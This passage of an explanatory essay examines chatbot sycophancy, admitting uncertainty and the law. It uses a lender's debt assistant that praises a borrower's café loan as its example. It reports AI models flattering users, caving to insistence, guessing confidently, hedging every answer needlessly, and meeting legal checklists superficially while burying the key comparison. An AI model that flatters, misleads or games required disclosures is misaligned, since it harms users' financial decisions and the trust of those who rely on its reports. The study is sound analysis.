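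These failure rates are good for comparing models but too high to describe everyday use, because the researchers built two versions of every scenario and, when a DeepSeek model failed on only one, kept that one. The most common failure was giving in to a user who insisted without offering new evidence. The opposite fault, refusing to change position when the user produced good evidence, never occurred. Of all the failures, 94% came after the first reply, so a deployer that checks only an assistant's first reply would miss nearly all of them.

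The researchers also tried different instructions. Telling the models to put accuracy first sharply reduced sycophancy but made them more likely to ignore or misrepresent what users had shared about themselves. Another prompt asked for accuracy and proportionate warmth together. The table gives the share of conversations that failed on each count:

| Model and instructions | Sycophantic | Failed to acknowledge the user properly |
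|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The combined prompt reduced sycophancy less than the accuracy-first prompt but avoided its coldness. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote it with their own scoring rules in mind, so it may do less well elsewhere. A company that measured only sycophancy would choose the accuracy-first prompt and might then find that customers disliked the result. It might wrongly blame honesty for a reaction caused by the cold tone. Anthropic seems to have had a similar concern with Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026. It describes the model as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but adds a caveat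 about "wet blanket" responses.

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and versions of GPT-5.6. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024. If competition for users were making chatbots more flattering, this measure should have risen. But it covers only first replies, so it misses cases where chatbots give in later in a conversation, which Pulipaka and colleagues found.

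Results also depend on how people reach the model. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, collected 57,000 replies to Reddit disputes, some through the companies' consumer apps and some through the programming interfaces that developers use. These are the shares of socially sycophantic results, pooled over four measures:

| Model | Developer access | Consumer app |
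|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Isley and colleagues criticise three of the four measures for penalising tact, and Klem and Peters agree that these may count some appropriate empathy. For the fourth, which is harder to dismiss, the researchers gave each model the same conflict from both sides and counted how often it told both people that they were not in the wrong. ChatGPT did this 24 percentage points more often in the app than through developer access. DeepSeek did it less often in the app, in 43.0% of conflicts compared with 82.3%. The study can't show which features of the apps caused the differences.

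This is compatible with the near-neutral scores that Isley and colleagues reported for GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models are different, but even the same model could produce both results. A model that never blamed anyone would clear both sides of every dispute, which would earn the worst possible score on Klem and Peters's measure. It would also judge the user's account and the neutral version identically, which earns a perfect 0.5 on the deference measure. Similarly, a lender's assistant that approved every spending plan, no matter who proposed it, would not be deferring to any particular borrower, but it would be useless to someone deciding what to do with $5,000.

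A lender usually builds its assistant through developer access to a model and adds its own instructions, so neither column of the table describes that assistant. The added instructions could make the model more or less flattering, and nobody can tell which from published scores for the underlying model.

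## Admitting uncertainty

The third premise also applies to admitting doubt. If customers reward validation over admitted doubt, tuning for engagement should produce an assistant that rarely says "I don't know". Researchers have studied why language models guess and how people react to a chatbot that admits doubt.

### Doubt, refusals and disclaimers

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often one is right. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, it rains on about seventy of them. Nobody can judge calibration from a single reply. Calibration also doesn't guarantee usefulness, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated too. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) extends the idea from answers to actions, because a model that acts for a user must keep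 deciding whether to go ahead, check its work or ask for help.

A chatbot can express doubt in several ways, and some sentences only resemble doubt. The lender's assistant could write any of these about the café:

| Sentence | Kind | What the borrower learns |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know whether the café will make money." | Abstention | The assistant has no reliable answer |
| "The café will probably lose money at first." | Hedging | The assistant has an answer, which may be wrong |
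| "A debt adviser could go through the accounts with you." | Referral to a human | Somebody else is better placed to help |
| "I can't discuss investments." | Refusal | A rule forbids an answer, whether or not the assistant has one |
| "This is not financial advice." | Legal disclaimer | Nothing about what the assistant knows |

A chatbot can admit ignorance and still attempt an answer. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this partial abstention and distinguishes it from full abstention, in which the model attempts no answer.

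The disclaimer is the easiest to mistake for candour. The lender's assistant attaches the same disclaimer to its remarks about the café, which it has almost no information about, and to the interest on the card, which it can work out to the dollar. The borrower therefore can't use the disclaimer to tell a guess from a calculation.

### What the assistant does not know

The assistant is uncertain about three things in the café case. It lacks facts about the café, including some that exist, such as the accounts, and some that nobody has yet, such as next year's takings. It knows little about the borrower's circumstances, such as how secure their income is and whether they have other debts. And it doesn't know what the borrower wants, because someone hoping for a profit and someone who would help the friend even at a loss could send the same message.

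The assistant can say which facts are missing and where to find them, but it has to ask users about their circumstances and wishes. Even a perfect forecast of the café's profits would not show how much the borrower values the friendship. Tuning for engagement penalizes asking, as Meta's trouble with clarifying questions showed.

### Why language models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

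Kalai and colleagues trace confident false answers, such as a wrong birthday, to two stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns patterns from text, but birthdays follow no pattern. The paper proves that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Any language model can be used as a classifier that accepts a statement when the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's rate of false statements must be at least roughly twice that classifier's error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. These results apply to the model before later training, which could teach it to say "I don't know".

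Chatbots often don't admit uncertainty, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives only partial credit. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Searching the web doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing still scores better on average whenever the search finds nothing.

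Their remedy is to charge for mistakes and to state the charge in the question. Choose a threshold t, and let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points while "I don't know" scores 0. For a model with a chance p of being right:

expected score of answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points and the expected score is 4p − 3. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 90% sure should answer, since it would gain 0.6 points on average. One that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain.

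The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and mostly declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone. But if each correct answer earned 1 point and each mistake lost 3, o4-mini would score about −210 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −46. When both models were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first comparison wasn't due to less knowledge.

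Kalai and colleagues also had models answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9%. But its right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%, so a developer competing on accuracy would have rejected the method.

### When doubt pays under an engagement reward

A deployer that tunes for engagement replaces the exam score with customers' reactions. Let g be the reward that a confident reply earns straight away, and n the reward for admitting doubt. If the confident reply is wrong, there is a chance s that the customer finds out while the deployer is still measuring, which costs c. Then:

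expected reward for confidence = g − (1 − p) × s × c

Admitting doubt is better when this is less than n, which happens when p is below 1 − (g − n)/(s × c). The exam rule is the special case where g = 1, n = 0, s = 1 and c = 4. A mistake then turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 3, and the threshold is again 0.75.

Suppose a confident reply earns 1 point, an admission of doubt earns 0.7, and a discovered mistake subtracts 2. If customers discover every mistake at once, the assistant scores higher by admitting doubt whenever it is less than 85% sure. If they discover only a tenth of its mistakes in time, guessing always scores higher. With these numbers, admitting doubt can score higher only if customers discover more than 15% of the mistakes before the measurement ends. A borrower who is told the wrong date for the next payment will discover the mistake within weeks, but one who puts $5,000 into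 a café on bad advice may need a year, which is too late for a weekly measure.

The formula also shows how an assistant could become too modest. If customers liked doubt better than confidence, n would be larger than g, and the threshold would rise above 1. The assistant would then earn more by expressing doubt even about things it knew for certain. A chatbot learns from customers' reactions to match its doubts to its knowledge only to the extent that customers discover its mistakes.

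### How people respond to doubt

Experiments can test whether people like doubt less than confidence. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were deliberately wrong. In two groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers opened with an expression of doubt, worded in the first person for one group and impersonally for the other. Participants could look things up elsewhere.

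| Outcome | No doubt expressed | "I'm not sure, but…" | "It's not clear, but…" | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Gave the correct answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | n/a |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | n/a |
| Willingness to use it (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | n/a |

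When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people were more accurate but less willing to use it. Both effects were statistically significant, while none of the differences between impersonal doubt and no doubt were. This is roughly what the third premise predicts, since the wording that helped people most also made them most reluctant to use the system. But their beliefs about its competence and honesty barely changed, so the reluctance may have more to do with convenience than with distrust.

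Much of the gain came from people relying less on wrong answers. When the AI was wrong and never expressed doubt, about 67% of participants ended up with its wrong answer, compared with 35% of those who never saw the AI's answer. In the first-person group, 56% ended up with the wrong answer when it didn't open with doubt, and 48% when it did. Since 48% is still well above 35%, the warning removed only part of the harm. This breakdown was exploratory, and each group saw only four wrong answers.

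Just over half of the participants who saw the system express doubt thought it had been unable to answer the question properly. A few thought the doubt was there to "absolve it of responsibility", like a disclaimer. A deployer that fills its replies with legal wording might teach customers to read real doubt as a disclaimer too, although the experiment did not test this.

The benefit to accuracy may depend on whether people can act on the warning. Kim's participants could search the internet, and those in the first-person group did so more often after a doubtful answer (34% of the time, against 23%). *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports less encouraging results. In one experiment, hedging lowered people's confidence and their acceptance of answers without making them more accurate. In another, confidence scores made people better at choosing which recommendations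 to accept, but their decisions did not improve because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. If a borrower can't judge a café's prospects, a warning that the assistant can't judge them either is of little help unless someone also points the borrower to the café's accounts.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), by Steyvers and colleagues, tests how well people can tell which of a model's answers are right. When people read ordinary explanations, their confidence in an answer was a worse guide to whether it was right than the model's internal confidence. The usual wording left out information the models had about their own reliability. Matching the wording of each explanation to the model's confidence, so that less certain answers sounded less certain, brought people's confidence closer to the models' actual accuracy for all three models tested.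 It also made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on an answer 96% of the time when it opened with "I am certain it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Kim's participants still went along with hedged answers more than 70% of the time, perhaps because those answers came with a full explanation and links to sources. In *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, design guidance based partly on Kim's experiment, Microsoft suggests phrases such as "I am 60% confident that…" but warns that they can backfire and tells designers to test them on their own users.

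A deployer can't run that test by reading its chat logs. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice, and observes that conversation records show what people write next but mostly not what they believe or decide. The borrower might thank the assistant for its honesty and still invest in the café.

### How often current models abstain

Current models have much more knowledge than the ones in Kalai's experiments, but some still guess freely. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark covering law, health, business and other fields, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalise abstention. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of its answers right and a net score of 67, so about 12% are wrong and 9% are partial answers or abstentions. When it doesn't get the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time,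 compared with only 4% of the time for Gemini 4 Carbon. A low rate doesn't indicate broad knowledge. The very small LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest, at 8%, so a deployer would need to look at both this rate and the share of right answers.

A model that abstains often may still not abstain at the right times. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with the option to abstain, and then replaced the correct choice with another wrong one. When the correct choice was available, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained 36% to 49% of the time, and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. Removing the correct choice raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The small increase is partly excusable, since a model that couldn't identify the correct answer wouldn't detect its removal. But abstention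 rates differed far more between models than between the two versions of the questions, which suggests that abstention depends more on a model's general tendency than on whether it can answer the question.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports a similar test on six benchmarks. When no right answer was available, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of eleven models, still answered 17% of the questions on its easiest benchmark and 54% on a medical one. The Qwen models answered 90% to 100% of such questions on every benchmark.

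Even when the instructions state the penalty for a mistake, larger models use their confidence too little in deciding whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the penalties in their scoring rule. All four abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 each would have scored better by never answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) likewise found that a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters abstained more when the instructions set a higher threshold and when its own confidence was lower.

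Smaller models can appear to follow such a rule without doing so. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. A lender whose assistant abstained much more often after a change to its instructions could easily mistake the effect of the new wording for an ability to recognize its limits.

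### Would customers leave?

The commercial objection to admitting uncertainty is that people want answers and will leave a chatbot that keeps telling them it has none. Kim's experiment partly supports this. Willingness to use the system fell by a third of a point on a five-point scale, and one participant called the doubtful version "very non-committal". But that system was a poor example of candour, because it expressed doubt about half of its answers at random, so the doubts didn't help users tell which answers were wrong.

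A deployer could have its chatbot express doubt only where it is warranted and say exactly what is in doubt. Suppose the lender's assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. It has low confidence in 100 of its answers, and half of those are right. If it hedges only those 100, borrowers can learn that hedged answers are right 50% of the time and unhedged ones about 94% of the time. If it hedges all 1,000, borrowers can't tell which answers are less reliable, and they have to read ten times as many hedges.

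Some evidence supports this approach. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment with a music-recommending chatbot in which accurate signals of confidence raised trust the most, without encouraging people to rely on it too much. The results of Steyvers and colleagues are consistent with this. Marking the specific parts of an answer that are doubtful also seems to help some people. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some participants said that marks on individual words guided them to what needed checking, though others complained that they had no idea where the marks came from. Finer detail is not always better. Twelve participants who saw marks on the relations between facts checked nothing, compared with five who saw one doubt score for the whole answer and four who saw marks on words.

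None of these experiments tracked whether people came back. Well-placed doubt plausibly has little downside, and the one clear measurement of a downside comes from badly placed doubt. But a lender would have to run its own trial to find out how many borrowers it would lose.

### When every reply carries a hedge

Heavy hedging can leave customers worse off, even though it protects an assistant from being caught out. In Kim's first-person group, a doubtful opening made people about 8 percentage points more likely to reach the right answer when the AI was wrong, and 3 points less likely when it was right. If those effects held for other systems, hedging every answer would help people only when the system was right less than about 74% of the time. For an assistant that was right 95% of the time, it would lower people's accuracy by between 2 and 3 points. The estimates are rough, but blanket warnings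 are likely to do more harm as an assistant improves, because they give people reason to ignore more good answers.

In the café case, the good answer gives the $1,200 figure. If the assistant instead wrote "I'm not sure, but you might possibly save something on your card", the borrower could fairly think the café and the card were equally uncertain, when only the café is.

Overcautious assistants can also score well on tests that don't measure helpfulness. An assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model whose answers were all wrong would be perfectly calibrated if it gave each one 0% confidence. A lender that checked only for errors or only for calibration could therefore approve an assistant that helped nobody.

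### A reply the borrower can use

The careful reply in the original case was candid, but it left the borrower's wishes out. This version covers all three kinds of uncertainty:

> I can see you want to help your friend. I'm an AI, and I can't tell whether the café will make money. You could ask to see its accounts, which would show what it owes and expects to earn, and ask what you'd get in return. The card is easier to work out. Every $1,000 you pay off saves about $240 in interest over a year, so $5,000 would save about $1,200. But I don't know how you'd manage if your income dropped. If you kept $2,000 for emergencies and put $3,000 towards the card, you'd still save about $720. Would you need the café money back, or would you be happy to give it to your friend? If you'd need it back, a debt adviser can go through the accounts with you before you decide.

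Each time the assistant admits doubt, it also offers a way to act on it. It can't forecast the café's profits, so it names the documents that would help. It doesn't know how secure the borrower's income is, so it offers a split that would be reasonable if the income is shaky. It can't know how much the friendship matters, so it asks. It gives the interest figures with no hedge beyond "about", because they follow from the balance and the rate. The lender could add "This is not financial advice" at the end, but that wouldn't change how clear any of this is.

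The reply also refers the borrower to a person who can read the accounts, but only if the answer to the question makes that necessary. A general suggestion to "seek professional advice" would have been easier to write and to ignore.

This reply is longer than the flattering one and takes more effort from someone who came for encouragement. A borrower in a hurry might read only the first sentence. But the closing question gives others a reason to answer, and their answers would change the advice. If the borrower would gladly give the money away, the 24% return the café would have to match no longer matters much, and the assistant should help work out how large a gift they can afford while keeping up with the repayment plan.

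## What legal compliance does and does not require

The lender's assistant identified itself as an AI, stated nothing false and put "not financial advice" next to its praise of the café plan. A manager might call that compliant, but the word can mean several things. It can mean that the lender met a specific duty, such as telling borrowers that they are talking to a machine. It can mean that the lender acted lawfully under broad standards, such as a ban on unfair practices, though following a checklist can't guarantee this. It can also mean that the lender treats its borrowers well, or just that nobody has sued it, perhaps because no borrower thought a $1,200 loss was worth a lawyer's fee.

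None of these guarantees the others. An assistant that gave excellent debt advice but never disclosed that it was an AI could break a specific duty while serving borrowers well, and the flattering assistant may meet its specific duties while serving them badly. The argument's fourth premise is that the law forbids particular acts and does not require a deployer to serve the chatbot's purpose. This premise is much easier to defend for specific duties than for broad standards.

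### Why a list of duties cannot spell out a purpose

Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle in advance what people must do, from standards, which leave a judge or regulator to decide afterwards whether someone complied. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so rules are cheaper overall for conduct that recurs often in much the same form. Disclosing that a chatbot is a machine fits that description, because any user may start a conversation without knowing it, but praising a spending plan doesn't, because whether the praise is deserved depends on the plan.

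*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, explains why rules cannot cover every case. Nobody can write a complete contract, which would state what each party must do in every circumstance, because drafters cannot foresee everything, some terms cost too much to spell out, and courts could not verify whether others were met. In the paper's example, a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room with a vase in its path. If it only maximises its reward, it will knock the vase over when that is quicker. A human worker would walk around the vase even if the contract never mentioned it, because people fill gaps in their instructions with shared norms, and courts fill gaps in contracts with implied terms.

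Lawmakers who try to list a chatbot's duties face the same difficulty that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe in specifying rewards for AI systems, which is that they can't cover every situation. If the right reply to a spending plan depended on just ten yes-or-no facts about the borrower, a complete list would need 1,024 entries. With twenty facts, it would need more than a million. A chatbot could easily satisfy a short list without doing its job. If a law required debt assistants to state the borrower's balance and interest rate whenever spending came up, an assistant could write "What a generous plan! Your card balance is $8,000 at 24%, and I can't wait to hear about the café." If lawmakers added a duty to compare the plan with paying off the card, the assistant could put the comparison after three paragraphs of congratulation. Tuning for engagement makes such replies more likely,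 since it favours whatever wording raises engagement within the listed limits.

### Laws written for chatbots

Most American laws aimed at chatbots concern companionship. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with such laws by mid-2026. All of these laws require reminders that the user is talking to an AI, as well as a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Most exempt customer-service tools. IAPP's *A view from DC* says that in many ways these bills "seek to regulate loneliness", a concern far removed from debt advice.

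Two of the laws were the models for the rest. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), known as SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled, and must publish its self-harm procedure. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York's companion law covers systems designed to simulate a human-like relationship. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines these as systems that remember past conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and sustain a dialogue on personal matters. The next section, *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), sets out the duty to detect suicidal users and refer them to a crisis line.

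Later laws restrict the techniques that keep people talking. One is Washington's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026). *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) compares it with Oregon's SB 1546 and California's law. New York added a second law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), which the governor signed on October 28, 2026.

| Law | Start date | Exemption for customer service | Restriction on praise |
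|---|---|---|---|
| New York (2025) | November 5, 2025 | Used solely for customer service | None |
| California (2025) | January 1, 2026 | Used only for customer service | None |
| Washington (2026) | January 1, 2027 | Lost if the chatbot sustains a relationship and tends to stir emotions | No "excessive praise" meant to create attachment or prolong use by minors |
| Oregon (2026) | January 1, 2027 | Solely for customer service, financial services and some other uses | No variable rewards or affirmations to maximise engagement by minors |
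| New York (2026) | January 1, 2027 | Only if the chatbot cannot respond on other topics | No flattery or sycophancy, unless the operator has established that the user is an adult |

None of these restrictions on praise was in force in December 2026. The start dates are easy to get wrong. The law firm Wiley says in *AI Chatbots: How to Address Five Key Legal Risks* (2025) that all of California's law takes effect in July 2027, but only the annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention begin then.

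The lender probably breaches neither law that was already in force, because its assistant does customer service and says that it is an AI. The lender could lose California's exemption if the assistant became a regular confidant, since the exemption covers bots used only for customer service. Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warned before SB 243 became law that plaintiffs might try to apply it to any chatbot that shows human traits or sustains a relationship. Without the exemption, the lender would need a self-harm procedure and, for known minors, break reminders, but its assistant could still praise the café.

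Tuning for engagement could make the lender lose its exemption under Washington's law. An assistant that remembers the borrower, asks about the café every week and tends to stir emotions could legally count as a companion chatbot. Even then, the ban on excessive praise protects only minors, and the borrower is an adult.

New York's 2026 law covers nearly any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, although its title mentions only minors. Customer-service bots are exempt only if they cannot respond off topic. An operator outside the exemptions may use flattery only after establishing, by an approved method, that the user is not a minor, and the user's own word is not enough. A lender whose assistant will also chat about weddings would therefore have to confirm borrowers' ages, perhaps from its existing loan records, or stop the assistant from flattering anyone. Once the lender has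 confirmed that a borrower is an adult, the assistant can be as sycophantic as before.

The law leaves "flattery" and "sycophancy" undefined. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Gluck asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A court that used the sycophancy test Isley and colleagues criticised could penalise a chatbot for kindly telling a teenager that an idea was bad. Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) made a similar complaint about Washington's bill and asked for requirements that are "clearly defined, testable, and objective". Such requirements would help companies know when they had complied, but they are also the easiest to meet without serving the customer.

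According to Wiley, Utah requires people in licensed occupations to disclose their use of generative AI at the start of certain high-risk interactions, including some in finance. The lender's assistant would meet this requirement with its first sentence.

### Europe's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has a transparency rule much like the American ones. Since August 2026, providers of systems that talk to people have had to design them so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A chatbot that says "I'm an AI" meets this requirement.

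The Act's ban on manipulation, in force since February 2025, covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A companion provision bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, which might include serious debt.

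The lender would dispute nearly every part. It would argue that its assistant used ordinary praise and that nobody at the company set out to manipulate borrowers. The second defence may be weak, because the Act's preamble says that a provider or deployer need not intend the harm. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also say that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training even if nobody planned them. The preamble counts damage to financial interests as harm, but a regulator would still have to show that praise for the café appreciably impaired the borrower's judgment and that the loss was significant. If one borrower forgoes $1,200, the loss might not be significant enough, but a $5,000 loss followed by a default might be.

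Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that the ban in principle covers harm that accumulates over time but is unlikely to prevent it in practice, because a chatbot can influence people through a long series of conversations that each seem insignificant. Krook writes about therapy chatbots, but a debt assistant that praised a $50 purchase every few days would raise the same problem. No single reply would distort a major decision, yet the borrower could fall hundreds of dollars behind. Krook also considers disclosure a poor remedy, because users can become attached to a system they know is artificial. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, labelling a reply as AI-written lowered trust but not influence, which lends this view some support.

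### Unfair and deceptive practices

General consumer law applies to the lender even if no chatbot law does. SB 243 provides that its duties add to those under other laws. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive practices by most companies, although banks answer to other regulators. States have similar laws.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. An omission can be deceptive, but usually only if it leaves a false impression. The friendly reply never mentioned the card, and if the borrower took this to mean that the card did not matter, the lender might have to answer a claim of deception. The lender would argue that the borrower already knew about the debt and that praising someone's generosity implies nothing about interest.

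The lender's advertising may give a regulator stronger grounds to act. Wiley describes the FTC's case against DoNotPay, which had marketed a chatbot as a "robot lawyer". The agency alleged that the company had not checked whether the output was fit for legal use, and the company settled. The law firm Baker McKenzie likewise warned in February 2026 that companies must ensure their chatbots "do what they are represented to do". Deception law comes closest to enforcing an intended purpose when it holds companies to such claims, and the AI Act also defines intended purpose partly by a provider's sales materials. If the lender advertises that its assistant gets people out of debt, and its own records show that it does not, the advertisement could be unlawful even if every reply is true. A lender that promises only "support with your finances" takes less risk.

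A practice can be unfair without a false promise. The FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The flattering assistant could plausibly be found unfair under this test. The agency has long accepted that a small loss to many people can be substantial, and the benefits of flattery are hard to see. The main dispute would be whether borrowers could have avoided the loss by asking someone else. They could have, but someone who has just been told that a plan is generous has less reason to ask.

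American consumer finance law also bans abusive practices. Under the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, these include taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's reasonable reliance on a company to act in the consumer's interests. A lender that offers an assistant to help with debt invites that reliance. If the lender also issued the card, it would keep the $1,200 in interest that the borrower could have saved, which seems to be an advantage. Whether that advantage was unreasonable would depend on what the lender knew about its assistant and how it responded. Of the general American standards, this one comes closest to a test of whether the chatbot served its purpose.

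The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices lists practices that are always unfair and adds a general ban on conduct that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour. It also bans leaving out information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision about the trader's product. The café is not the lender's product, so praise for it seems to fall outside this ban. But the borrower was also deciding whether to pay down a card. If the lender issued that card, leaving out the $1,200 might count as a misleading omission. The same reply could therefore be lawful for an independent debt service and unlawful for the card issuer.

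### The Air Canada border

In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but it linked to a page where the airline said it did not give the reduced fare after travel. Moffatt flew and then applied, and the airline refused.

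British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss. Air Canada suggested that it was not responsible for its chatbot's statements. The tribunal rejected this and saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a company's website against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but it is hard to fault on those facts.

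The lender would be in the same position if its assistant falsely told borrowers that they could skip three payments without extra interest. The statement would be specific, the lender's own terms would contradict it, and borrowers would lose the extra interest they paid as a result. Baker McKenzie makes the same point about chatbots that invent discounts or company policies.

"What a generous plan!" gives a court much less to assess. It contains no claim about the café's profits, the card or the lender's terms that could be checked for accuracy, and the borrower may have been generous. A tribunal that analyzed this reply as it did Air Canada's would stop at the second step.

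In many common-law countries, courts can hold an adviser liable for careless advice as well as for false facts if the adviser took on responsibility for it and the client reasonably relied on it. A lender whose debt assistant wrote "The café is a better use of your savings than the card" might be liable on this basis. The disclaimer may help the lender argue that it never accepted responsibility and that relying on the reply was unreasonable. A deployer can therefore reduce its legal risk without making its chatbot any more useful.

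### Duties framed by results or loyalty

Some financial regulation does require firms to serve their customers well. Since July 2023, the UK's Consumer Duty has required financial firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. They must also monitor their customers' outcomes and act when these are poor. The Duty covers consumer lenders, and a chatbot that supports borrowers would ordinarily be part of the lender's service.

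A single flattering reply might not breach the Duty, which does not guarantee good results or stop customers from making their own choices. The borrower who takes a $2,000 holiday after seeing the $480 cost has no grounds for complaint. The tuning is harder to defend, because the lender judged its assistant by engagement without checking whether the repayment plans worked. That looks like a breach of the monitoring requirement even before anybody loses money. If the lender learned that the assistant was encouraging people to spend their savings and did nothing, the harm would also be foreseeable.

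As a general statement, the fourth premise is therefore false for a British lender. British law doesn't use the term "intended purpose", but its requirement to help customers pursue their financial objectives comes close to the assistant's purpose. Borrowers cannot sue for a breach of the Duty itself, which is its weakness, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and the regulator can act on its own.

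Suitability rules are more specific about advice. Under EU law, a firm that gives investment advice must ask about the client's knowledge, experience, financial situation, ability to bear losses, objectives, and risk tolerance, and can then recommend only what suits them. American brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend securities. These duties would rule out endorsing the café without knowing whether the borrower had an emergency fund. The careful reply asks some of the same questions an adviser would have to.

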